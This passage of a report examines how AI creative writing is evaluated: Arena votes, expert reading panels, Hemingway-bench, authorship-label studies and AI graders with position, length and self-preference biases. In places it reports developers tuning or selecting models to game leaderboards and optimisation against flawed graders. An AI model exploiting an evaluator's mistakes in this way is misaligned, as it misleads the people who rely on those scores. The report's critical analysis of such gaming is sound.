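The identical entries had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. By the usual formula for the largest of several random draws, the highest-scoring of 27 identical entries would then score about 20 points too high by chance. The paper's simulated gains are less reliable, because it reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

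Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to Arena's data. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Such removals make long-run trends less reliable because old and new models have fewer opponents in common.

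Access to Arena data can raise a model's score. Researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. The version trained with 70% Arena data had a win rate of 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, compared with 23.5% for the version trained with none. The Arena data helped little on other tasks, which suggests that the model had adapted to Arena's prompts and preferences rather than improved in general.

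Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that an AI grader scores ArenaHard, so the ArenaHard result involves no human votes, and that the size of the simulated gains depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also said, correctly, that the identical entries had overlapping margins of error, but a company that sees both scores can still publish the higher one.

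The two sides' figures on data access are close when both include models with downloadable weights. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and their total rises to 38.6% when they add those with downloadable weights. On private testing, Arena said that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It had also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this skips over the main problem, because companies could still use the scores to choose which version to release.

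New votes after release can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the developer chose a version to suit voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena acknowledged in April 2025 that the Llama 4 entry on its leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version and promised stricter rules.

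According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 2025 the site has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The same month, it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal which model wrote them, with little effect on the rankings.

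A larger change came in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These chats have longer and harder prompts and more often involve coding. Arena found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so it added terms to the rating calculation to correct for both. The changes probably make the current leaderboard more accurate, but a plot of ratings across those months compares results from different procedures.

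### Who votes, and how carefully

Careless votes, like other unreliable judging, shrink the rating gaps between models. If 30% of voters chose at random, a 241-point lead among careful voters would appear as a 156-point lead. Filtering out random voters could therefore widen the gaps even if the models hadn't changed.

It is uncertain how many votes are careless. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has an interest in the answer, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward answers that look impressive over correct ones. But picking between two answers at random would produce only 50% disagreement, so Surge's figure would mean that Arena's voters did slightly worse than chance, unless ties or the selection of votes explain it. That is hard to reconcile with the Arena founders' finding that the crowd largely agreed with experts.

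Voters are also self-selected, and Liu describes them as mostly English-speaking and comfortable with technology. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in a sample of 1.26 million from 2023 and 2024. A creative-writing rating therefore measures what these people like in response to their own prompts. Blind reading tests are needed to find out whether experienced readers of fiction would rank the models in the same order.

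There is less evidence that voters reward sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) than the common complaint suggests. One of Liu's features, a sycophancy score, had no statistically significant relation to winning (p = 0.72). But the score relied on surface features of the text, so it could easily miss subtle praise for a user's bad poem. The Llama 4 episode shows that a company can tune a model to please voters, but it doesn't show that flattery pleased them.

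Voters' standards have risen too. Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs of models that never changed, so that any trend had to come from something other than the models. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from May 2023 to August 2024. The trend was similar when the researchers followed the same voters over time, and it barely changed when they controlled for the type and difficulty of prompts. (The data did not include the prompts themselves, so some of the rise could still come from harder requests.)

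Rising standards affect ratings much less than they affect approval. Among the votes in 2024 that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat. Over the full period, the average rating of the models on the site rose by 245 points, enough for a typical model from August 2024 to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the share of comparisons in which voters rejected both answers went from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end. If readers of fiction behave the same way, the results of a yearly survey asking whether AI stories are good enough could stay flat while the stories improve.

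## Blind reading tests with experts and ordinary readers

In a reading panel, researchers recruit judges, give them all the same task, and hide who or what wrote each text. Panels collect far fewer votes than arenas, but they can include human writing, so they can show whether AI writes as well as people do.

### How a reading panel works

The classic method is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Her premise was that nobody can write down objective criteria for creativity, but people who know a field can still recognise it. Several such people independently rate the same set of works, each in a different random order. They use their own idea of creativity and compare the works with one another, not with the best ever produced. If the ratings agree well enough, the researcher uses their average as the measure of creativity.

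Judges who agree may still share a bias. They also rate each work only against others in the same set, so scores from two panels can't be compared unless both panels rated some of the same texts.

A student story contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came close to this design in 2024. Three literary scholars read 41 entries blind and made their own notes before they compared lists and added up the scores. Park, the head judge, reports in *Creative Writing and AI* (2026) that people alone wrote 16 of the stories, AI alone wrote four, and people and AI together wrote 21. All four AI-only stories finished in the middle of the ranking, and a collaboration won. Most entrants had less than a year's practice, so the AI was being compared mainly with novices. Park gives no figure for how well the judges agreed. The judges had also agreed on guidelines beforehand, which Amabile's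 technique avoids because discussion can increase agreement without making the judgments more accurate.

A panel can judge a story as a whole or judge its plot, originality and other qualities separately. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which Tuhin Chakrabarty and four colleagues introduced in *Art or Artifice?* (2024), takes the second approach. It consists of 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned, grouped under four headings from E. Paul Torrance's older test of creative thinking (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration). Ten expert writers applied the tests to 48 stories by professional authors and 2023 chatbots. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the chatbots' stories.

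Those chatbots are long out of date, but the format is still useful because the answers show where a story fails. Like other rubrics, it has a ceiling, and a story can improve on individual criteria while getting worse overall, as happened in Motwani and colleagues' training runs. A panel can judge both the whole story and each criterion if it gives the overall verdict first, before the criteria can influence it.

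### AI imitations of famous authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared expert and ordinary readers. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, three writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

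The AI models wrote under two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples as the human writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's prose. They excluded the original passages on which the test was based from this training.

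The same 28 writers then judged the passages, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated readers recruited online. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order and chose the better written one. In a separate task, judges also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation. They had to justify each choice in two or three sentences that pointed to the text. The researchers used these reasons to help catch people who were choosing at random, and also excluded anyone who rushed or used AI to write the reasons. The general readers made about 87% of the 10,920 judgements.

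The study reports its results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage 75% of the time, the odds of the AI winning are 3 to 1, and the odds of the human winning are 1 to 3. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is 9. A ratio of 1 means an even split, and a ratio below 1 means readers chose the human passage more often. In a choice between two passages, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it makes the preference look stronger than it was. For example, a ratio of 8.16 corresponds to a 74% win rate, while ordinary odds of 8.16 to 1 would correspond to 89%.

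The table shows each odds ratio with the share of choices that went to the AI:

| AI condition | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | MFA-trained | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| Prompting alone | General | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Fine-tuned | General | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When the AI was only prompted, trained readers clearly preferred the human passages, while general readers saw no difference in style and somewhat preferred the AI passages for quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages for both style and quality. The trained readers' preference on quality was modest, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 63%.

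That last result rests on 270 judgements of only 30 AI passages, because each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which was compared with three human ones. The interval allows for differences between readers, but not for the chance that another 30 passages would have done better or worse. The AI won most of the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors, which is some reassurance. However, this count combines experts and general readers, and 21 of the 24 readers for each pair were general readers.

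The two conditions also differed in scope, with 50 authors and three models in the first and 30 authors and one model in the second. That probably can't explain the rise from 27% to 58% among trained readers. A bigger limitation is that the task was imitation. The fine-tuned models had trained on each author's complete works in almost exactly the test's format, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and were writing in someone else's voice. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a plot is coherent. The study is good evidence that AI can imitate an author for a page, but not that it writes better fiction.

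The change between the two conditions matters as much for tracking progress as the win rates. Trained readers rejected GPT-4o's writing, among other models', but preferred it after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model and generating a novel's length of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. A yearly test of ordinary chatbots therefore measures how developers have tuned them as well as what the underlying models can do. Scores could rise quickly if a developer changed only the default style.

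It is less clear why fine-tuning worked so well. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were less likely to choose passages that Pangram scored as more likely to be AI-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of AI habits such as clichés, but the density of clichés explained only 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices.

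### Hemingway-bench

Studies like this one are run once, and the models they test soon go out of date. Surge AI has a panel of professional writers who judge new models, and it publishes the results on a leaderboard called Hemingway-bench. The company sells expert judgements and training data to AI developers, so it profits if developers come to distrust crowd votes and AI graders. A developer that bought judgements from the same pool of writers could also train its models to suit those writers' taste.

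The judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. By the launch they had made more than 5,000 blind comparisons between pairs of models. They rated each response overall and on eight dimensions: implicit intent (what the user wanted but didn't spell out), creativity, writing quality, truthfulness, coherence, instruction following, verbosity and humour. The prompts include bedtime stories, emails to landlords and harder requests, such as a poem in the style of the 1950s Beats.

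Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places at launch. By August 2026 they had fallen to 9th, 8th and 17th of the 35 entries on Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* leaderboard. The last column below assumes that the ratings use the same 400-point scale as Arena's:

| Model | Rating | Interval | Predicted win rate for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,118 | 1,097–1,139 | – |
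| Gemini 3.6 Flash (2nd) | 1,075 | 1,053–1,097 | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,054 | 1,030–1,078 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,015 | 995–1,035 | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 806 | 785–827 | 86% |

Claude Fable 5 has a fairly clear lead. The next 13 entries are within 37 points of each other, and each rating is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so their order means little. As on Arena, newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is slightly below Opus 4.6. The version matters too, since GPT-5.2 Chat is 36 points above the default GPT-5.2.

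Professional judges don't appear to see much faster progress than ordinary readers do. On Arena's creative-writing board, Claude Fable 5.2 should beat Gemini 3 Pro in about 56% of votes. On Hemingway-bench, which uses professional judges, the figure for Claude Fable 5 against the same Gemini model is 59%, and the intervals are consistent with anything from about 55% to 63%. The two boards use different prompts, so this is only a rough comparison. Hemingway-bench also compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether any of them writes as well as a professional.

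Surge AI also publishes some of its judges' written reasons, and these can be more informative than the ratings. One prompt asked for a story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The judge rejected the version by Kimi K2, a Chinese model, and counted four metaphors in its first five sentences. The judge also objected that the story ran on until the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife, although the prompt was about starting college. Anyone can check these complaints against the story. (The AI grader behind another leaderboard, EQ-Bench, preferred the Kimi story.)

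A judge's written reasons can also show that a choice had a weak basis. Another prompt was for a story of quiet observation about a man who strongly dislikes cats but helps a neighbour look for one. The judge chose Claude Opus 4.5's story and complained that Gemini 3 Flash's began too bluntly for a heart-warming tale. The judge was therefore partly rewarding a warmth that the user hadn't requested. Gemini's blunt opening is about the man's dislike of cats, which was in the prompt, whereas Claude's story describes his feeling as closer to indifference. Claude's may still be the better story.

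### The Villanova study and authorship labels

Readers' ratings also depend on who they think wrote the story. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University separated this effect from the effect of the writing in a 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making*. They gave each participant one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, and told them, truthfully or not, that a person or an AI had written it. The published paper had 1,682 participants in this experiment, according to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, but the abstract of the preprint, *Bot or not*, gives 1,498.

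Il Foglio reports in *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers'* (2026) that readers rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than stories written by people. Readers rated a story about 3% higher when they believed a person had written it.

The 6% and 8% describe these six stories well, because about 280 people read each one, but they are much weaker evidence about AI and human stories in general. Even if authorship made no difference, the three AI stories would take the top three places one time in 20, however many people read the stories, because there are 20 ways to pick three stories out of six. All three would beat the human story on their own theme one time in eight.

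Testing more stories makes it easier to tell a real difference in quality from luck. Suppose the average ratings of stories from the same source have a standard deviation of about 10%. If a study compares three AI stories with three human ones, the gap between the two groups' ratings has a standard error of about 8%, which is larger than a 6% gap in quality. With 50 stories in each group, the standard error falls to 2%, and a 6% gap would be hard to put down to luck. The choice of stories would still matter, because a researcher could pick weak human stories or unusually good AI ones.

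Popular blind tests often share this weakness. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each on a blog, and readers preferred the AI-written ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI's. With so many readers, the 54% is very precise for those passages, but how well it applies to other passages depends on how many the quiz used and who chose them.

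The evidence for the label's effect is stronger, because Sears and Weisberg randomly assigned both labels to the same stories, so differences between the stories can't explain it. Other studies have found the same bias. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which readers marked down stories labelled as AI whether or not an AI had written them. In a later project, researchers ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. The bias persisted even when they tried to reduce it, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

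In the Villanova study, people with a more positive view of AI gave higher ratings to stories with the AI label. Attitudes to AI may well change from year to year, so ratings in a yearly survey that reveals authorship could rise or fall even if the writing stayed the same.

Readers still guess who wrote a text when the author is hidden, and they are often wrong. Sears and Weisberg had another 905 people read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and say which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, where chance is 50%. People who said they knew a lot about fiction did no better, but people who knew more about AI did. Park reports that all three judges in the Santa Barbara contest felt certain that AI had played a large part in one story that a student had written alone.

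Readers' guesses about who wrote a text can affect their ratings even when the guesses are wrong, since false labels do. So trained readers in the fine-tuning study may have rejected the prompted passages because the prose was bad, or because it sounded like AI and they disliked AI. Researchers can investigate this by asking judges, after they vote, which text they think the AI wrote. If the judges who guess wrong still prefer the human text, dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation.

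### Expert judgement or expert taste

Trained readers rejected prompted AI prose that general readers slightly preferred. The trained readers may have noticed faults that the others missed, or the two groups may like different things. Carelessness among the general readers can't explain the result, because they chose the AI prose 57% of the time, and random choices would have pulled that figure towards 50%.

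The trained readers agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.41 with prompting alone and 0.67 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. A kappa of 0.67 implies that two trained readers picked the same passage in about 84% of pairs, even though the AI won only 58% of their votes. They evidently saw large differences between individual passages and often thought the human one was better.

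This agreement could come from skill at reading or from shared taste. All 28 trained readers came from leading American writing programmes, where they may have learned the same taste, and they also wrote the human passages. A panel of romance editors or literary critics from another country might agree with each other just as much but prefer different passages.

Enough general readers can also give a stable verdict. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single judge, the standard formula for averaged ratings gives 19 general readers a reliability of about 0.62 with prompting alone, against 0.68 for three trained readers. The cost may be similar. Three trained readers cost $22.50 per quality comparison, and 19 general readers at $15 an hour would cost about $24 if each took five minutes.

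A follow-up experiment could help separate skill from taste. After general readers had voted, the researchers would show them the experts' written reasons and let them vote again. For example, Surge AI describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Readers who missed this error and change their vote after learning of it were judging with less information than the experts, while those who still prefer the story have different taste. Some readers would need to see reasons for the opposite choice, because people may be swayed by any confident argument. Chakrabarty and colleagues already have written reasons from both groups that could be used for this test.

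Both explanations are probably partly right. Almost any reader would count a vanishing chair or an ignored instruction as a fault, but some readers enjoy dense metaphor. The choice of panel therefore affects when AI appears to catch up with people. The prompted models of 2024 had already overtaken MFA-trained writers at producing a page of prose in a famous author's style when judged by general readers' votes, but were far behind when judged by trained readers' votes. A yearly study that recruits both groups should publish their votes separately, because the combined votes could favor either side depending on how many of each group it recruited.

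## Using AI models as graders

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, having three trained readers compare two passages cost $22.50. A full test of a new model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a public leaderboard for short fiction, costs about $10 because the judge is another language model. An AI grader can also read hundreds of stories in an afternoon, and anyone with the same prompts, code and grader can repeat the test.

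### How EQ-Bench scores a story

The current version of the benchmark, described in the Japanese guide *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, has 32 writing prompts. The model under test answers each one three times, producing 96 texts. The prompts deliberately ask for things that language models do badly, such as humour, romance, movement through a physical space and unusual first-person narrators, because most models write presentable answers to easy prompts. That would give the grader little basis for telling the models apart.

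The grader, Claude Sonnet 4 according to the guide, first reads each text alone and marks it against a rubric. These marks give the model an absolute score and a rough estimate of its rank. The grader then compares the model's texts with those that similarly ranked models wrote to the same prompts. It names a winner on each of nine criteria and records the size of each win with one to five plus signs. Six criteria are qualities to reward (character, originality, writing quality, coherence, following the prompt, atmosphere) and three are faults to avoid (cliché, showy vocabulary, needless metaphor). A rating program weights the wins by their size, and the comparisons continue until the ratings settle.

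EQ-Bench anchors its scale by fixing DeepSeek-R1 at 1,500 and the much smaller Ministral 3B at 200. This limits how much scores drift when new models are added, but it also stretches or squeezes the scale. A 400-point gap on EQ-Bench therefore doesn't mean 10-to-1 odds that the higher-rated model wins a comparison, as it does on Arena.

The test is repeatable only while the grader stays the same. Surge AI describes EQ-Bench's grader as based on Claude 3.7, so the grader has probably changed at least once.

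### Known errors and what the remedies leave

A constant bias in a grader does little harm to a trend unless models change in the direction the bias favors. If a grader overrates long stories, the trend is unaffected as long as stories stay the same length from year to year. If they get longer, the bias inflates later scores more than earlier ones.

Many graders are swayed by which text comes first. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare over 4,000 pairs of story passages in both orders. Both verdicts matched a professional screenwriter's on only about 1,400 pairs, or 35%. On a separate test, Gemini agreed with screenwriters 60% of the time. If Gemini was also 60% accurate on the 4,000 pairs, the other 25 points came from pairs on which its verdict flipped with the order. Each of those pairs has one right verdict and one wrong one, so they must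 make up about half of the total.

The usual remedy for a grader that favors a response because of its position is to grade each pair in both orders and treat a split verdict as a tie. EQ-Bench also swaps the order, according to Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*. This doubles the cost of grading, and it doesn't correct a grader that is consistently wrong. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, a grader gave the same verdict on overall quality in both orders for 83% of 30 pairs, but it matched a human reader's verdict on only 40% of them (a kappa of 0.08). On whether the stories followed their instructions, it was less consistent (77%) but matched the reader more often (63%). The sample was small, with one reader per pair. Readers could also declare a tie, so 40% isn't necessarily worse than chance.

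Length is harder to deal with, because people like longer stories too. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) collected pairs of stories from Reddit, and the longer story was more popular in 65% of pairs. A grader trained on such pairs learned to pick the longer story most of the time. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

EQ-Bench instead cuts every text to 4,000 characters (roughly 700 words), which can remove the ending of a story. Its sister test of emotional intelligence cuts texts for pairwise comparisons but usually not for rubric scores, so length can affect the two scores differently. A third option is to estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it, as LMSYS (2024) did for Arena votes. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al.) splits a grader's preference into a part that doesn't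 depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and a part that reflects how much information the text contains. In fiction, some of that second part is real quality, so any of these corrections can remove too much.

Graders also tend to favour their own writing. Yang, Qiu and Deng (2026) measured this in 20 models by building pairs of responses of nearly equal quality, so that any preference for the grader's own response was bias. More capable models weren't reliably less biased, and some were more biased. Having the grader score several dimensions separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

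EQ-Bench uses a Claude grader and doesn't correct for bias toward Claude models, so it may overrate them. A leaderboard can bar graders from scoring their own company's models, but then different graders score different models. If one grader is more lenient than the others, its own company's models don't receive its higher scores and can rank lower as a result. The rule also doesn't stop a Claude grader from scoring, and possibly overrating, another company's model that learned to write from Claude's output.

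Dense metaphor can impress a grader even when the rubric penalises it. Surge AI published the EQ-Bench grader's verdicts on the overwritten story about leaving for college that its expert judge rejected. On the two criteria about verbosity and poetic overload, the grader did favour the plainer story, by three plus signs in total. On the other seven it favoured the overwritten one, by 28. One of the seven was instruction following, although the story runs on for years after college. Adding a penalty for purple prose therefore wasn't enough, because the grader's good impression carried over to everything else. A heavier penalty would have changed this result, but it would also punish writers who use metaphor well. (One example chosen by a critic can't show how often this happens.)

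Rubric scores bunch near the top. EQ-Bench replaced its second version because the grader could no longer separate the best models. Harder prompts and pairwise comparisons spread the scores out again, but EQ-Bench now measures how models handle their weak spots, such as humor. If all models became funnier next year, scores could jump even if the stories ordinary users get had barely changed.

### GPT-5.2 on two leaderboards

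Version 4 of Lech Mazur's story board placed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first. In August 2026, GPT-5.2 was near the bottom of the expert-judged Hemingway-bench. It would be easy to conclude that AI graders can't recognise good writing, but the two boards differ in almost everything:

| | Mazur board, version 4 | Hemingway-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model setting | Medium reasoning | Default |
| Task | Story of 600–800 words with ten required elements | Stories, poems, emails, business documents |
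| Judges | AI graders with an 18-question rubric | Professional writers choosing between two texts |
| Result | 8.51 out of 10, 1st | 30th of 35 |

The default setting may involve much less reasoning, and planning probably helps a model fit ten elements, such as a character, an object and a motive, into a short story. The rubric heavily rewards using these elements. In the earlier version that Epoch AI describes, the 16 questions cover six general qualities and the use of each of the ten elements, so most appear to concern the elements. Hemingway-bench had also added newer models by August, which pushed older ones down the ranking.

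Reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.2 with high reasoning ranked only 145th of 425 on Arena's creative-writing board in November. The rubric format is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning still came fifth of 23 when Mazur switched to pairwise comparisons in April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro came 15th in that pairwise ranking, while the older Gemini 3 Pro came 8th on Hemingway-bench.

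The remaining explanations are the tasks and the judges, and we can't separate their effects using these results. Professional writers could settle the question by comparing a sample of Mazur's stories blind. For now, the 8.51 is good evidence that GPT-5.2 can, in the opinion of AI graders, write a short story that meets a long list of requirements, but it is weak evidence about anything broader.

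Surge AI blames the graders, reporting that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. That is below chance if the experts always had to pick a winner. Surge has a commercial interest in this result, and "as little as" implies that other comparisons came out higher. Surge also gives no sample size. With 100 pairs, a grader guessing at random would agree with the experts 43% of the time or less in about one test in ten.

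Some of the disagreement may also come from using a fiction grader on other kinds of writing. One of Surge's examples is a text message from an upset mother. The EQ-Bench grader preferred a reply that reads like an FAQ. It praised the reply's "clear organization" and gave it four plus signs for "world and atmosphere", a criterion that makes sense only for stories.

EQ-Bench doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the 43% figure. Its documentation, as the Japanese guide quotes it, had already acknowledged part of the problem by warning that the grader has its own taste and biases and that the scores aren't objective.

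### Graders trained on human judgements

Developers can train a grader on human choices instead of using a general-purpose model. Fein and colleagues used r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers paired two stories only if the more popular one was also newer. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with nearly equal votes. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing. Training on much larger collections with less filtering produced worse graders.

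On the test pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained grader, agreed with Reddit's voters 73% of the time. A far smaller model trained on the pairs reached 78%. Both figures are for stories written by people, and the trained grader did much worse on new AI stories. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained grader picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred its best to its worst only 56.4% of the time, although the extremes of a large batch should be the easiest to tell apart. Either the grader didn't transfer to AI prose, or the stories were so alike that readers had little reason to prefer one over another.

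Li and colleagues, at Alibaba, used professional screenwriters instead of Reddit users. Their grader writes an analysis of two story passages and then chooses one. It agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The researchers say poetry and screenplays still need testing.

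These two studies give conflicting evidence on whether a grader should reason before it chooses. On LitBench, adding written reasoning lowered a trained grader's accuracy to 72%. In Li and colleagues' tests, a trained grader that gave only a number was 54.1% accurate, barely better than chance. One possible reason for the difference is that LitBench had about ten times as many human-labelled pairs, which may have been enough for a model to learn readers' taste without writing out its reasoning.

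In more recent work, several AI graders discuss a text. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, gave three graders different roles and let each look up the most relevant of the others' notes instead of rereading the whole discussion. This used 63% less text than an earlier discussion method and was about as accurate as an individual human annotator. For stories, the graders judged coherence, realism and whether the plot was complete, which are easier to agree on than originality. Matching one annotator is also a modest standard, because individual readers often disagree.

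### Training and measuring with the same grader

A grader that is wrong a third of the time can still be useful for training. Li and colleagues used one to train a story-writing model, then asked people to compare its stories with other models' on 300 new prompts. The annotators preferred the trained model's story in 72.4% of cases and the starting model's in 17.5%, and the rest were ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they preferred the trained model's story in 59.1% of cases and Gemini's in 25.4%.

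People preferred the model trained with the grader that writes an analysis to the one trained with the grader that gives only a number. This fits Motwani and colleagues' formula, in which the gain from each choice is proportional to the grader's accuracy minus one half. That difference was 0.183 for the grader that writes an analysis and 0.041 for the number-only grader, so each choice by the number-only grader should bring less than a quarter of the gain.

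This result is convincing because people did the final measuring. If the grader used in training had done it, the score would have risen whether or not the stories improved. A grader's score reflects both real quality and the grader's mistakes, and training pushes up whatever raises the score. Suppose quality and mistakes are unrelated, follow bell curves and vary equally from story to story. Among stories picked for their high scores, an independent judge would then find, on average, only half the advantage in the grader's scores, because the other half is error.

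Switching to another company's AI grader may not make the grading independent. Li and colleagues expanded their grader's training data with pairs that several models, including Gemini and Claude, all judged the same way. A Claude grader would therefore share some of the preferences that the story model had learned to satisfy.

A developer can select for the mistakes of a leaderboard's grader without training on it directly, for example by trying ten versions of a model and releasing the one with the best EQ-Bench score. Surge AI says that many leading labs have noticed EQ-Bench scores falling as creative writing gets better. It offers no data, but heavy optimisation against a flawed grader could produce this pattern.

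### Validating a grader before trusting a trend

EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* includes an early test of graders, comparing candidates by how widely they spread the models' scores, how much they favoured themselves and their own family, and how closely their scores followed Arena ratings. Any faults in Arena's votes carry over into the last check. A fuller validation for a long-running trend would go roughly as follows.

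1. Collect human verdicts on the kind of writing the trend will cover, with several readers per pair. Measuring an agreement rate of around 70% to within five points takes about 320 pairs. A grader that passes on fiction needs a new test for health advice, even where physicians write the rubric.

2. Compare the grader with a single reader. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery* found that AI scores had a correlation of 0.63 with readers' average scores for structure but only 0.44 for originality. The three readers hardly agreed with one another about originality (0.04, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the lower figure isn't necessarily the grader's fault.

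3. Try to fool it. Swap the order, pad a good story with empty sentences, contradict an earlier detail, or add a metaphor to every line. The verdict shouldn't change in the first case, and the score should fall in the others.

4. Measure agreement separately for old and new models. Suppose each year's model really beats the previous year's in 70% of pairs. A grader that picks the better story 75% of the time will report a 60% win rate. If its accuracy falls to 55% as the stories get better and harder to tell apart, it will report 52%, and steady progress will look like a standstill.

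5. Keep the grader fixed, and overlap the old and new graders when it has to be replaced.

6. Repeat a small blind test with readers every year, on stories that played no part in training or choosing the models. If the grader reports a large gain and the readers see none, the grader's trend shouldn't count as progress until someone has explained the difference.

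## Creativity tests and measures of novelty and diversity

Voters, reading panels and AI graders judge finished writing. Psychologists also measure creativity indirectly, with tests that take a few minutes and don't involve writing a story, and researchers now give the same tests to language models. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different and unusual answers to an open question.

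### How the two main tests work

In the Alternative Uses Task, which dates from 1960, test-takers list new uses for a common object. Building a house is an ordinary use for a brick, and using it as a paperweight is a more original one. Scorers can count the answers (fluency), count the categories they fall into (flexibility), measure how detailed they are (elaboration) and rate their originality. An answer counts as original if few other people give it, or if human raters find it unusual. People who give more answers tend to score higher for originality, which favours language models, since they can list a hundred uses on request.

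Rating answers by hand is slow, so AI models now do much of the rating. A widely used scorer called OCSAI reached a correlation of 0.81 with human raters, according to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026).

The newer Divergent Association Task needs no raters. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and the usual procedure scores the first seven valid ones. A program looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning based on the words that tend to appear near it. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is small for "cat" and "dog" and close to 1 for unrelated words. The score is

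score = 100 × average distance over all pairs of words

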